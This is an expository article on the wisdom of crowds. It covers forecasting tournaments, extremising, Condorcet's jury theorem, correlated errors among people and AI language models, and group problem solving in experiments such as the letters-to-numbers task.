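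In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) accepts that a simple average often has only a modest advantage over a random forecaster. He argues that the size of the advantage depends on who is in the crowd and how researchers collect and combine the forecasts.

### Markets, polls and superforecasters

The largest test of those choices was a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency, IARPA, ran from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, the winning team, gave probabilities for geopolitical events. Each season the project invited the top 2% to join an elite group, the "superforecasters". *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) reports that elite teams were more accurate than professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified information.

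The project collected forecasts through prediction polls and prediction markets. In a prediction poll, people state probabilities and a formula combines them. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a price of $30 for a contract that pays $100 implies a probability of about 30%. In the final season, the project ran both systems on the same 136 questions. Each system had an elite crowd and an ordinary crowd more than three times as large.

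Atanasov and colleagues measured the crowds' accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. It runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst), and someone who always answers 50% on yes-or-no questions scores 0.5.

| System | Ordinary crowd | Elite crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.215 (404 people) | 0.173 (122 people) |
| Team poll | 0.203 (430 people) | 0.156 (139 people) |

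The choice of forecasters mattered more than whether they used a market or a poll. The elite crowds scored about 21% better overall than the ordinary ones, while the difference between markets and polls was too small to rule out chance. Even a plain average of the elite forecasts beat a weighted and adjusted average of the ordinary crowd's forecasts.

The selection was fair in that everyone in the elite group had earned a place in an earlier season. But most of the ordinary forecasters were newcomers, so practice may explain some of the gap. Many elite forecasters also chose whether to join a market or a poll, while the project assigned ordinary forecasters at random, so the comparison between the two systems is less reliable for the elite group.

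In earlier seasons, polls had done better than markets in which traders could deal only with each other. Such markets work poorly when few people want to trade. In the third season, the project randomly assigned more than 1,300 people either to a market of that kind or to one with an automated dealer that always quoted a price. The market with the automated dealer was more accurate, especially on questions that attracted few traders. Markets were also as good as polls at identifying skilled forecasters. Traders who reached the elite group through their market earnings later forecast about as well in polls as people who had qualified through polls.

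### Pushing averages away from 50%

The guesses about the weight of Galton's ox fell on both sides of the truth, so their average could be closer to it than any single guess. Probability forecasts of a yes-or-no event can't fall on both sides, because the truth is always 0% or 100%. On any single question, the average is therefore never closer to the truth than the forecast of whoever gave the actual outcome the highest probability. The average can beat the best member only over a series of questions.

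The Good Judgment Project adjusted its averages by extremising, which means pushing them away from 50%. If p is the average probability, the adjusted probability is

pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ), with a above 1

This is the same as raising the odds to the power a. A forecast of 75% has odds of 3 to 1. The project used a = 1.5 for ordinary teams, which turns those odds into 5.2 to 1, or 84%. For elite teams it used 1.32, which gives 81%.

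The adjustment helps partly because probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, point out that random error therefore tends to pull an average towards 50%, though it doesn't do this to the median. For example, someone who should say 98% can easily say 80% by mistake but can't say 116%.

People may also know different things. *Aggregating Forecasts*, a set of course slides, gives the example of three students who each see a 75% chance that the Federal Reserve will cut interest rates, and argues that the class's combined forecast should probably be higher. Suppose each student started at 50% and then found an independent piece of evidence that made a cut three times as likely as no cut. Together, their evidence gives odds of 27 to 1, or a 96% chance. If their evidence had all come from the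 same article, the right answer would still be 75%.

How far to push the average toward 0 or 1 therefore depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. This may be why the elite teams needed less adjustment, since well-informed people have less to learn from one another. Forecasts improve when a formula can go beyond the range of the individual opinions, and Satopää and colleagues (2014) argue that this makes sense if each person holds part of the evidence. If people differed only through random noise around the right probability, the best combined forecast should normally lie inside that range.

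Extremising can make forecasts overconfident. Moving a forecast from 75% to 84% improves the Brier score on average only if such events happen more than about 79% of the time. If the crowd shares a mistake, extremising makes it worse. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* also warns that analysts can tune the exponent after the fact. The Good Judgment Project avoided this by setting its exponents from earlier seasons.

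Past answers can also determine how much weight each forecaster gets. Douven tested this with 15 AI language models. The models gave probabilities for yes-or-no questions from a human prediction market, without searching the internet. He fitted the weights on 160 older questions and tested them on 94 newer ones. The models were less accurate than the human market, but their weighted combination beat each model and their mean and median. A simple linear formula did about as well as a neural network, so most of the benefit came from weighting the models differently.

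## Majority voting and correlated errors

A group choosing between two answers, such as guilty or not guilty, usually counts votes instead of averaging estimates. Voting also lets mistakes cancel, because the group is right as long as more than half of its members are. The reliability of a large crowd's vote depends mostly on whether its members make mistakes on the same questions.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

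The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the basic result in 1785. His jury theorem assumes that one of two answers is correct and that every voter has the same probability p of choosing it, with p above 1/2. It also assumes that the votes are independent, so that one voter being right makes no other voter more likely to be right. For an odd number of voters n, the probability that the majority is right is

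P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to k = n

Here k is the number of voters who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of n. If three voters are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two with probability 0.432, so the majority is right 65% of the time. The table shows the results for larger groups.

| Voters | Each right 51% of the time | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 40% of the time |
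|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 60% | 40% |
| 11 | 53% | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 58% | 98% | 2% |
| 1,001 | 74% | Almost 100% | Almost 0% |
| 10,001 | 98% | Almost 100% | Almost 0% |

Under these assumptions, a crowd can beat its best member by a wide margin. Eleven people who are each right 60% of the time do as well together as an expert who is right 75% of the time, and 101 of them do far better. The last column shows that if each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, adding enough voters makes a wrong decision almost certain.

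### Why huge crowds are not infallible

Taken literally, the theorem implies that a large enough electorate is practically never wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue in *Jury Theorems* that this conclusion is false in almost every real application because the assumptions about voters are faulty.

Independence is hard to achieve even when voters don't talk to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that a secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but their votes still have common causes. Jurors hear the same witnesses, speak the same language and sit in the same hot room. If one juror is wrong, the evidence is more likely to have been misleading, so the other jurors are more likely to be wrong too.

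Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine an innocent defendant who looks exactly like the murderer on security footage. Most jurors who see the footage will vote to convict, so a majority of a thousand jurors would be more likely to convict than a majority of twelve.

Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that Condorcet's two assumptions, that jurors are competent and that their errors are independent, are almost never justified together. Across many trials, jurors are competent but make correlated errors. If we look at a single trial and take the footage as given, whatever else sways each juror may well be independent, but the jurors may not be competent. In this case, the footage makes each of them more likely to be wrong than right.

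They keep independence within each question but weaken the competence assumption to what they call a tendency to competence. Voters may be worse than chance on some questions, but their probability of being right must be any given distance above 1/2 at least as often as it is the same distance below. For instance, questions that voters get right 70% of the time must be at least as common as questions they get right 30% of the time. Larger groups are still more reliable under this assumption, but their accuracy levels off below 100%. The limit is the share of questions on which the shared evidence makes a voter more likely to be right than wrong, plus half the share on which it leaves voters at exactly 50%.

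Voters' errors also become correlated when they copy an opinion leader. Suppose each voter would be right with probability p on their own, but switches to the leader's answer with probability c. When the leader is wrong, a voter is right only if they don't switch and their own answer is right, which has probability (1 − c)p. A huge crowd outvotes a mistaken leader only if this is above 1/2, so c has to be below 1 − 1/(2p). For voters who are right 60% of the time on their own, the limit is one in six. If they copy the leader more often, the majority is right only when the leader is, even with millions of voters.

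### One expert against an infinite crowd

Suppose each voter is right with probability 0.7 on 70% of questions. On the other 30%, a misleading cue lowers that probability to 0.367. Average competence is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.367 = 0.6, the same as in the middle column of the table above. On any given question, the votes are independent.

| Voters | Right on easy questions | Right on misleading questions | Right overall |
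|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 37% | 60% |
| 11 | 92% | 18% | 69.9% |
| 25 | 98% | 9% | 71.3% |
| 101 | Almost 100% | 0.3% | 70.1% |
| Infinite | 100% | 0% | 70% |

An expert who answers 75% of the same questions correctly is more accurate than the crowd, whatever its size. Expanding the crowd from 101 voters to everyone alive changes its accuracy by about a tenth of a percentage point.

The crowd also becomes slightly less accurate as it grows beyond 25 voters. This can happen because the example violates the tendency to competence, as no questions have a competence of 0.633 to balance those with 0.367. If competence on the misleading questions were 0.3, mirroring the 0.7 on the easy ones, the crowd's accuracy would rise steadily from 58% towards 70%.

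In principle, one could tell from the vote count which questions are misleading. In a crowd of ten thousand, about 70% vote for the right answer on an easy question, while about 63% vote for the wrong answer on a misleading one. A rule that accepted the majority's answer when it had more than two-thirds of the vote, and chose the other answer when it had less, would almost always be right. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, credits Shapley and Grofman (1984) with showing that such rules can beat majority voting when votes are correlated. But anyone using one would need to know the two percentages beforehand, and a small mistake about them would make the rule reverse correct decisions.

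### Why the average correlation is not enough

In this example, any two voters' results are correlated at only about 0.10. The effective-number formula for averages would make an infinite crowd equivalent to about ten independent voters, who would be right roughly 75% of the time. The crowd is actually right 70% of the time, because a majority vote's accuracy depends on how competence is spread across questions as well as on the correlation.

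A 1993 result by Ladha, summarised by Pivato, helps explain this. Ladha considered exchangeable votes, meaning that the probability of any pattern of right and wrong votes depends only on how many are right, not on who casts them. Bruno de Finetti's theorem implies that such votes behave as if a random draw first set one level of competence for everybody and each person then voted independently. The example above has this form. Ladha showed that the majority can remain more reliable than a single voter under this kind of dependence, so Condorcet's main idea does not require full independence.

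It does require some restriction on how competence varies. In all three cases below, average competence is 0.6 and the correlation between any two voters is about 0.10.

| Competence across questions | Accuracy of an infinite crowd |
|---|---|
| 0.753 on half, 0.447 on half | 50% |
| 0.7 on 70%, 0.367 on 30% | 70% |
| 0.906 on 20%, 0.524 on 80% | 100% |

In the top row, the infinite crowd is less accurate than one of its members. In the bottom row, it is always right, because voters do at least slightly better than chance on every question.

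Pivato shows that huge crowds can converge on the truth despite correlation, provided the average covariance across all pairs of voters shrinks towards zero as the crowd grows. This can happen if each person is influenced by a few friends, since almost all pairs in a large population are then strangers. It does not happen if everyone reads the same misleading report, because that correlates every pair, whatever the crowd's size.

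### Weighting votes and finding different voters

Equal votes can waste a strong member's ability. If someone who is right 90% of the time votes with two colleagues who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 79% of the time. Dietrich and Spiekermann report the usual remedy from research on optimal voting rules, which is to weight votes by competence. When votes are independent given the correct answer and neither answer is favoured in advance, the best weight is the log odds of being right:

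weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

The weight uses a logarithm because independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds, and adding the logarithms of numbers is equivalent to multiplying the numbers. A voter who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. The stronger voter therefore outvotes five of the weaker ones but loses to six who all agree. A voter who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so the group counts that vote for the opposite answer.

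If everyone is equally competent, the weights are equal and only the margin matters. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives the example of 14 independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If they split 8–6, the margin is two votes and the majority answer is 84.5% likely to be right. By the same reasoning, a 501–499 split would be just as informative.

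Weighting votes doesn't help the crowd in the worked example, where everyone is equally competent and the same questions mislead everyone. As with averages, less competent voters who make different mistakes would help more. Suppose half of the crowd is replaced by people who are right 50% of the time on the easy questions and 70% of the time on the misleading ones. They average only 56% overall. But about 60% of the mixed crowd votes correctly on the easy questions and 53% on the misleading ones, so the majority in a huge crowd gets both kinds right.

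### Small panels

A group that cannot find such voters may do better by staying small. On easy questions, a handful of people gets most of the benefit of voting. On misleading questions, a small panel still has some chance of reaching a correct majority by luck, while a large crowd has almost none. Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos (2015), in *Wisdom of Randomly Assembled Small Crowds*, proposed this as a reason committees rarely have more than 40 members.

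*Social learning strategies*, a set of lecture slides by Galesic (2017), collects estimates of how often individuals are right on easy and difficult questions in four fields. The table combines these estimates with an assumption, made here for illustration, that 80% of questions in each field are easy. An infinite crowd would then be right 80% of the time in all four fields.

| Field | Individual, easy questions | Individual, difficult questions | Individual, overall | Best panel size | Best panel's accuracy |
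|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | 88% | 34% | 77% | 5 | 83% |
| Medicine | 81% | 41% | 73% | 11 | 85% |
| Economics | 86% | 43% | 77% | 9 | 86% |
| General knowledge | 86% | 38% | 76% | 7 | 84% |

These sizes are close to the five to nine members Galesic recommends and to the five to seven in the Santa Fe Institute's account of the research. In all four fields, individuals' accuracy is further above 50% on easy questions than below it on difficult ones. Galesic calls this a friendly environment. In an unfriendly one, the best choice is either a very large group or a single person.

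The gain over a huge crowd is only three to six percentage points, and it depends on nobody being able to tell which questions are difficult. The panel members are also chosen at random, and an expert who is reliably right 90% of the time would beat every panel.

### Errors that AI models share

Correlated errors are difficult to measure in people because few studies have the same large group answer thousands of questions separately. AI language models can do this easily, without seeing one another's answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they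 came from different companies.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) shows how correlated errors affect voting. It tested 15 models on 305 questions with four options each. The most popular answer was right 84.3% of the time, which beat 11 of the models but not the best one, at 90.5%. The average model scored about 75%. If 15 models that good made independent errors, their majority would be right about 98% of the time. When models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

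At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Manrique and colleagues take this to mean that the models collectively know the answers but voting cannot recover them. The figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because at least one of 15 independent random guessers would be right on 98.7% of four-option questions. Some of the shared errors also came from flaws in the test. Among the ten hardest questions, two relied on a document that the models did not receive, and one had an inconsistent answer option.

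Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found the same pattern with nine models from seven families. In three of the four tests, the models judged how pieces of text were related, and in the fourth they chose the better of two AI answers. Kohli also estimated how accurate the vote would have been if the models' errors had been independent.

| Test | Majority vote | Best model | Vote if errors were independent |
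|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| The same task with other sentences (SNLI) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Which explanation fits a story (AlphaNLI) | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Which AI answer is better (RewardBench) | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The nine models were equivalent to only about two independent models. Weighting their votes by accuracy raised the score on MNLI only from 72.0% to 72.2%. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI questions, whereas fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. Even when the models were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time.

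Stronger models also make correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested three leading models from different companies, each 91–93% accurate as a judge. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

A vote cannot be right when every voter is wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that all 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of language models predicted about 2%. Chen also proved that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often every model fails, for much the same reason that the three crowds with equal correlations had such different limits. In Chen's data, gains came from combining models that failed on different questions, not from simply adding more models.

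Combining models from different families may do little to reduce shared errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, trained simple classifiers to judge claims from models' internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families rather than the same family lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. How often two judges are wrong together depends on each one's error rate as well as on the correlation between their errors, so a partner's lower accuracy can cancel the benefit of its greater independence.

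### What carries over to people

The arithmetic applies to any voters, whether people or models. If a shared cue misleads most people on 30% of questions, their majority vote will be wrong on those questions however large the crowd. Some cues may mislead both groups, since a wrong option that most models choose could also attract most law students.

People's errors may be less correlated than those of AI models, because the models learn from heavily overlapping text, while people have different jobs, upbringings and sources of information. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent voters on the three text tests, about twice the figure for the models. However, those tests defined the correct answer as the majority view of 100 annotators, so a large human crowd was right by definition. This makes people's errors look more independent than they would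 against an outside standard. The professional forecasters in the previous section were judged against such a standard, and they shared a large part of their errors.

These AI tests also leave out much of what people do in groups, because the models only cast votes. In a group of lawyers, for example, one who knows the relevant statute can show it to the others.

People do not seem to allow for correlated evidence on their own. In *Too Good to be True*, Fehrler, Hochleitner and Janas (2024) ran an online experiment in which individuals and groups of three made decisions from signals that could be correlated. In some situations, too much evidence for one answer was a reason to doubt it, just as a seller may have paid for a product's reviews if all of them are glowing. The published paper reports that participants did poorly overall and that groups were about as accurate as individuals.

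## Tasks where one correct answer is enough

On a disjunctive task, such as finding a proof or the bug in a program, one person with the right answer is enough. A bigger group is more likely to contain such a person, but the others still have to recognise the answer and adopt it. A majority vote discards a right answer if only a few people have it.

### The Lorge–Solomon model

In 1932 the psychologist Shaw published an experiment that social scientists still cited two decades later as evidence that groups solve problems better than individuals. She gave three puzzles to 21 students working alone and to five groups of four. In one puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat for two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries. Across the three puzzles, the groups succeeded 53% of the time and the individuals 8%. Shaw attributed the groups' higher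 success rate to the interaction between their members.

Lorge and Solomon (1955), in *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, showed that much of this gap could have arisen without any interaction. They assumed that a group solves a problem whenever at least one member could have solved it alone. If each of N people has a probability p of solving it, the group's chance of success is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. The same formula gave a thousand mathematicians, each with a one in a thousand chance, a 63% chance of finding a proof. Ten thousand of them would be almost certain to find it. If p is zero, the group's chance is zero however many people try.

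The table compares Shaw's groups with what the formula predicts from the individuals' success rates.

| Puzzle | Individuals who solved it | Predicted for groups of four | Groups that solved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jealous husbands crossing a river | 3 of 21 | 46% | 3 of 5 |
| Missionaries and cannibals | 0 of 21 | 0% | 3 of 5 |
| Moving a stack of discs | 2 of 21 | 33% | 2 of 5 |

The formula is consistent with the results for the first and last puzzles, although five groups are too few for a strong test. It fails on the missionaries puzzle, which three groups solved but no individual did.

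Lorge and Solomon proposed that members had pooled partial solutions. If one person can manage only the first stage of a problem and another only the second, neither can solve it alone, but together they can. This version of the model reproduced Shaw's results, but only because they chose the shares of people with each ability to make it fit. They assumed that 20% of people could solve the missionaries puzzle alone. If that were true, the chance of all 21 individuals failing, as they did, would have been less than 1%.

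In principle, a group can still do much better by combining its members' progress on different stages of a problem. Suppose a problem has three stages and each person has an independent 10% chance of completing each one. One person in a thousand can then solve the whole problem, and a group of twenty has a 2% chance of including such a person. If members can pick up where others left off, the group has a 68% chance of solving it.

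Psychologists later used the simple formula as a baseline, as Hoppe did in *Individual and Group Memorization and Problem-Solving*. A group that succeeds more often than the formula predicts has probably gained from interaction.

The formula assumes that people succeed or fail independently, so it can overstate what a large crowd can do. Suppose the average person solves one problem in a thousand, but nobody can solve 90% of the problems and each person has a 1% chance of solving each of the rest. Using p = 0.001 for every problem would suggest that ten thousand people can solve nearly all of them, when they would actually solve only 10%.

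### How good the best person is

On tasks with better and worse answers, the result depends on the best member's ability. If ability follows a bell curve, the best of N people is on average no more than √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean, a limit that grows very slowly with N. The figures below come from *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* and from an approximation in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024).

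| Number of people | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |
| 8 billion | 6.4 |

Going from a thousand people to a million raises the expected best by about as much as going from one person to twelve.

A small rise in the maximum can still decide whether anyone solves a particular problem. About one person in 3.5 million is at least five standard deviations above the mean. If a problem requires that much ability, a thousand random people have a 0.03% chance of including someone who can solve it, and a million have a 25% chance. The world has about 2,300 such people. If the problem requires seven standard deviations, there is about a 1% chance that anyone alive can solve it.

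These figures depend on the extreme tail of the bell curve, where there is little data to check them. Such estimates can be far off, as with height. If men averaged 171 cm with a standard deviation of 7 cm, the tallest of four billion should be about 215 cm. Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record, reached 272 cm because of an overactive pituitary gland. A rare cause like this can dominate the extremes of a distribution while hardly affecting its middle. Output can be even more uneven than height. Under the power law proposed for open-source developers, with an exponent of 3/4, having a thousand times as many people would multiply the top contributor's output by ten thousand.

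The table also assumes that people join at random. If the thousand most able people in the world are already working on a problem, recruiting another million does not raise the maximum. The newcomers can help only by trying something different or by having a lucky idea.

### One problem and many problems

On a single problem that nobody can split into stages, a group can do no better than its best solver, but the best solver may differ from one problem to the next. The following example shows three people attempting six problems.

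| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | 3 |
| Ben | – | – | Yes | Yes | – | – | 2 |
| Chloe | – | Yes | – | – | Yes | – | 2 |
| At least one of them | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | 5 |

Together the three solve five problems, while Ana, the strongest, solves only three. The bottom row is the union of their solutions.

A large crowd can solve far more problems than its best member. Suppose a thousand people each attempt the same thousand problems, and each person has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of solving each one. The average person solves one problem and the most successful probably solves five or six, but together they solve about 632.

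The gap disappears if abilities are nested, meaning that anyone who can solve a hard problem can also solve every easier one. The strongest person can then solve every problem that anyone else can. Real abilities lie between the two extremes. They are probably close to nested for arithmetic exercises of increasing difficulty, but not for research problems in number theory, topology and statistics, because few people master all three fields.

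In Shaw's experiment, no one solved more than one of the three puzzles, but between them the 21 participants solved two. Some AI benchmarks likewise count a problem as solved by humans if at least one tester solved it, which makes the human baseline higher than any single tester's score.

### Recognising the right answer

A group achieves the union only if it can tell which answers are right. Psychologists call a solution demonstrable if someone who has it can readily show the others that it is correct. Laughlin and Ellis proposed four conditions for this in 1986, which Levine and Smith (2013) summarise in *Group Cognition*:

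1. The group agrees on a system for working out the answer, such as algebra.
2. It has enough information to reach the answer within that system.
3. At least one member knows the answer and is able and willing to demonstrate it.
4. The other members can recognise a correct answer when they see one.

In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Anyone who can add can check that a 5-cent ball and a $1.05 bat come to $1.10. Jurors often can't check a verdict this way, because they can reasonably weigh the same evidence differently.

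Levine and Smith note that few group tasks fully meet all four conditions. How close a task comes to meeting them affects how many members must have the correct answer before the group adopts it. One is enough under "truth wins", while "truth-supported wins" requires two. The last column of the table shows how often a group of five would be right if each member independently had a 30% chance of finding the answer.

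| Rule | Correct members needed | Typical tasks | Group of five is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth wins | 1 | Algebra, puzzles with an obvious solution once seen | 83% |
| Truth-supported wins | 2 | Vocabulary, general knowledge, analogies | 47% |
| Majority wins | 3 | Jury verdicts | 16% |

Ana, Ben and Chloe would score five under truth wins. They would score only two under truth-supported wins, fewer than Ana would alone, because problems 2 and 3 are the only ones that two of them can solve.

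Good arguments can spread a correct answer through a group. *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014) describes results for the Wason selection task, a puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Between 10% and 20% of people solve it alone, but 70–80% solved it after discussing it in small groups. If 15% of people can solve it alone, a group needs nine members to have a 75% chance of including a solver. The groups were smaller than that, so discussion probably helped some of them find an answer that no member had at the start.

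In their own first experiment, 42 students answered the bat-and-ball problem and two similar ones. After each problem, they read another participant's printed argument. When students who were wrong read an argument for the right answer, they switched to it 45% of the time. No student who was right switched to a wrong answer. Because the students couldn't hear a confident tone of voice in print, they must have been persuaded mostly by the content of the arguments.

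Confidence can still mislead a group. Trouche and colleagues cite a 1997 experiment in which pairs solved easy mathematical problems. In 12 pairs the more confident member was wrong, and seven of those pairs adopted that member's answer. People who are right may also keep quiet. Aramovich and Larson (2013), in *Strategic demonstration of problem solutions by groups*, found that this happened when only one member had the right answer and was unsure of it.

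Truth wins can also fit groups' answers well even when a lone correct member usually loses. In *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types*, Massolo and Traversi (2025) had 24 groups of four or five Argentine students judge whether eight arguments were logically valid. Truth wins matched 78.6% of the groups' answers, slightly more than the 77.1% matched by truth-supported wins. But when only one member was right at first, the group was right just 27% of the time. Truth wins fitted well overall mainly because most groups had several correct members. Most of the cases where a lone correct member lost involved the same invalid argument, which had a believable conclusion, and some of those members may have been right only by guessing. When the arguments were about abortion, a majority rule fitted better.

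The fourth condition is harder to meet in specialised work, because colleagues may not know enough to check an expert's answer. *The Theory and Measurement of Expertise-Based Problem Solving in Organizational Teams* (2021) argues that the original account of demonstrability is poorly suited to lasting teams whose members have different expertise.

Large crowds also make the right answer harder to recognize, since they produce more wrong ones. Suppose a thousand mathematicians together submit one correct proof and fifty flawed ones. A reviewer who accepts every correct proof and 2% of flawed ones will accept the correct proof and, on average, one flawed proof.

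### Groups that beat the best individual

Under the Lorge–Solomon formula, a group that always recognizes a correct answer can still only match its best member on each problem. Groups have done better than that on letters-to-numbers problems, in which the letters A to J stand for the digits 0 to 9 in an unknown order. On each trial, participants propose a sum such as A + B, and the experimenter gives the answer in letters. They then guess the value of one letter and learn whether they are right. They try to work out the code in as few trials as possible.

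Some sums are much more informative than others. If A + B comes out as the two-digit number DG, then D must be 1, because two different digits never add up to more than 17. It is cleverer still to add all ten letters, which shows which letters stand for 4 and 5, because the digits from 0 to 9 add up to 45. Someone who would never have thought of this can see that it works as soon as another member explains it.

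Laughlin, Bonner and Miner (2002) first reported that groups have an advantage on this task in *Groups perform better than the best individuals on Letters-to-Numbers problems*. In a follow-up, Laughlin, Hatch and colleagues (2006) compared groups of two to five with the best of an equal number of people working alone. Groups of three, four and five proposed more complex sums and needed fewer trials than the best individual. Pairs had no such advantage, and groups of five did no better than groups of three.

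In *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two*, Wiley and Jensen (2006) found the same pattern with 90 students at the University of Illinois at Chicago. They stopped everyone after ten trials and counted a failure as eleven trials.

| Who solved the problem | Average trials needed |
|---|---|
| One person | 9.7 |
| Best of two people working alone | 8.9 |
| Pair | 8.9 |
| Best of three people working alone | 8.5 |
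| Group of three | 6.7 |

A group can beat its best member here because the problem takes many steps, and a different person may have the best idea at each one. Members can also catch one another's mistakes. In Wiley and Jensen's experiment, 60% of individuals wasted a trial on a sum equivalent to one they had already tried, compared with 53% of pairs and 20% of groups of three. The lower rate for groups of three could be due to chance, since there were only ten of them. The groups of three also chose more informative sums. After each trial, they had enough evidence to identify an average of 1.6 letters, compared with 1.2 for the best of three individuals.

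The reason pairs gained nothing is less clear. One possible reason is that neither person has a majority when two people disagree, whereas a third person can examine both arguments and take a side. Wiley and Jensen found that having one member with strong mathematical skills helped groups of three but not pairs, though this comparison involved only four such groups and nine such pairs.

Group performance on this task levels off at three members. The best of five individuals is usually better than the best of three, so if groups of both sizes perform equally well, the larger groups have a smaller lead over the best individual. If this pattern continued, a large enough crowd would include someone who could solve the code faster alone than a typical group could.

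Laughlin and colleagues called for tests on other problems, according to *The Psychologist*, a British Psychological Society magazine. An older experiment, *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, suggests that the advantage won't appear everywhere. Groups of four looked for a hidden rule and did only as well as the second-best of four individuals, or as well as the best when they had more time. In a typical version of this task, the experimenter lays down playing cards that follow the rule. The four of diamonds fits both "diamonds" and "fours", so a member who has the right rule cannot prove it until another card rules out the alternative. Levine and Smith report that groups in this position often choose the rule with the most supporters.

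## What interaction adds and costs in small groups

In the letters-to-numbers experiments, three people working together cracked a code in fewer trials than the best of three people working alone. We can't tell from one kind of puzzle how often that happens. Most experiments on group performance use a single task, and their results have conflicted for decades, partly because it was hard to tell whether two studies had conflicting findings about groups or had only used different tasks.

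### The same comparison on twenty tasks

*The Task Space*, a 2026 paper by Xinlan Emily Hu and colleagues, compares groups with individuals on 20 tasks under the same conditions. The researchers randomly assigned 1,231 people to work alone, in groups of three or in groups of six. The tasks included building words, typing, reasoning about moral dilemmas and playing Whac-a-Mole, and each task had three levels of complexity. The researchers compared the real groups with nominal groups, drawn from the people who had worked alone, for all 120 combinations of task, complexity and group size.

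Groups beat a randomly chosen member in 93% of these conditions and on 19 of the 20 tasks. They beat their best member in only 26% of conditions and on five tasks. Their performance ranged from three times worse than the best member's to 60% better. The best member was whoever scored highest on the task, partly through luck, so groups would probably have beaten a member chosen in advance somewhat more often.

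Some of the groups' wins over their best members are less impressive than they look, because the tasks let people's contributions add up. When asked to think of ways to group foods, groups produced 1.6 times as many ideas as the best individual. Suppose three people each list ten ideas alone, and their merged lists contain 24 different ideas. If the same people list 16 ideas as a group, they beat their best member by 60%, but they produce eight fewer ideas than they did working apart.

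### What predicts a group advantage

Hu and colleagues wanted to predict the result for a new task from its features. They scored 102 tasks from earlier research on 24 features, using ratings from online workers for all but one feature. They then fitted a statistical model to the results for 15 of their own tasks and used it to predict the results for the other five.

For comparison, they tried psychologist Joseph McGrath's 1984 typology, which sorts tasks into types such as generating ideas and solving problems with a correct answer. Knowing a task's McGrath type was no better than guessing the average result from the first 15 tasks. The model with all 24 features did better, and MIT Sloan's *How can managers best design teams and tasks?* (2026) reports that task features account for about 40–43% of the variance in results. The test used only five tasks, so a different five could change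 that figure considerably.

Hu and colleagues tested how much each feature mattered by shuffling its values and measuring how much worse the predictions became. Demonstrable correctness mattered most, accounting for about 20% of the model's error in predicting advantage over the best member and 15% for advantage over a random one. The amount of creative thinking a task required came next, at just over 10% for both. Groups also did better when they could divide a task into separate parts, and worse when nobody could be sure that a solution would work.

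Task features can also matter in combination. McGrath's typology puts Word Construction and Advertisement Writing together because both require people to generate ideas, but of the two, groups beat their best member only at Word Construction. Anyone can check whether a string of letters is an English word, so members can work in parallel and accept one another's answers. They have a much harder time judging whether a slogan will appeal to customers. Hu told Knowledge at Wharton that pooling different perspectives on an ambiguous problem can be very inefficient and lead to conflict.

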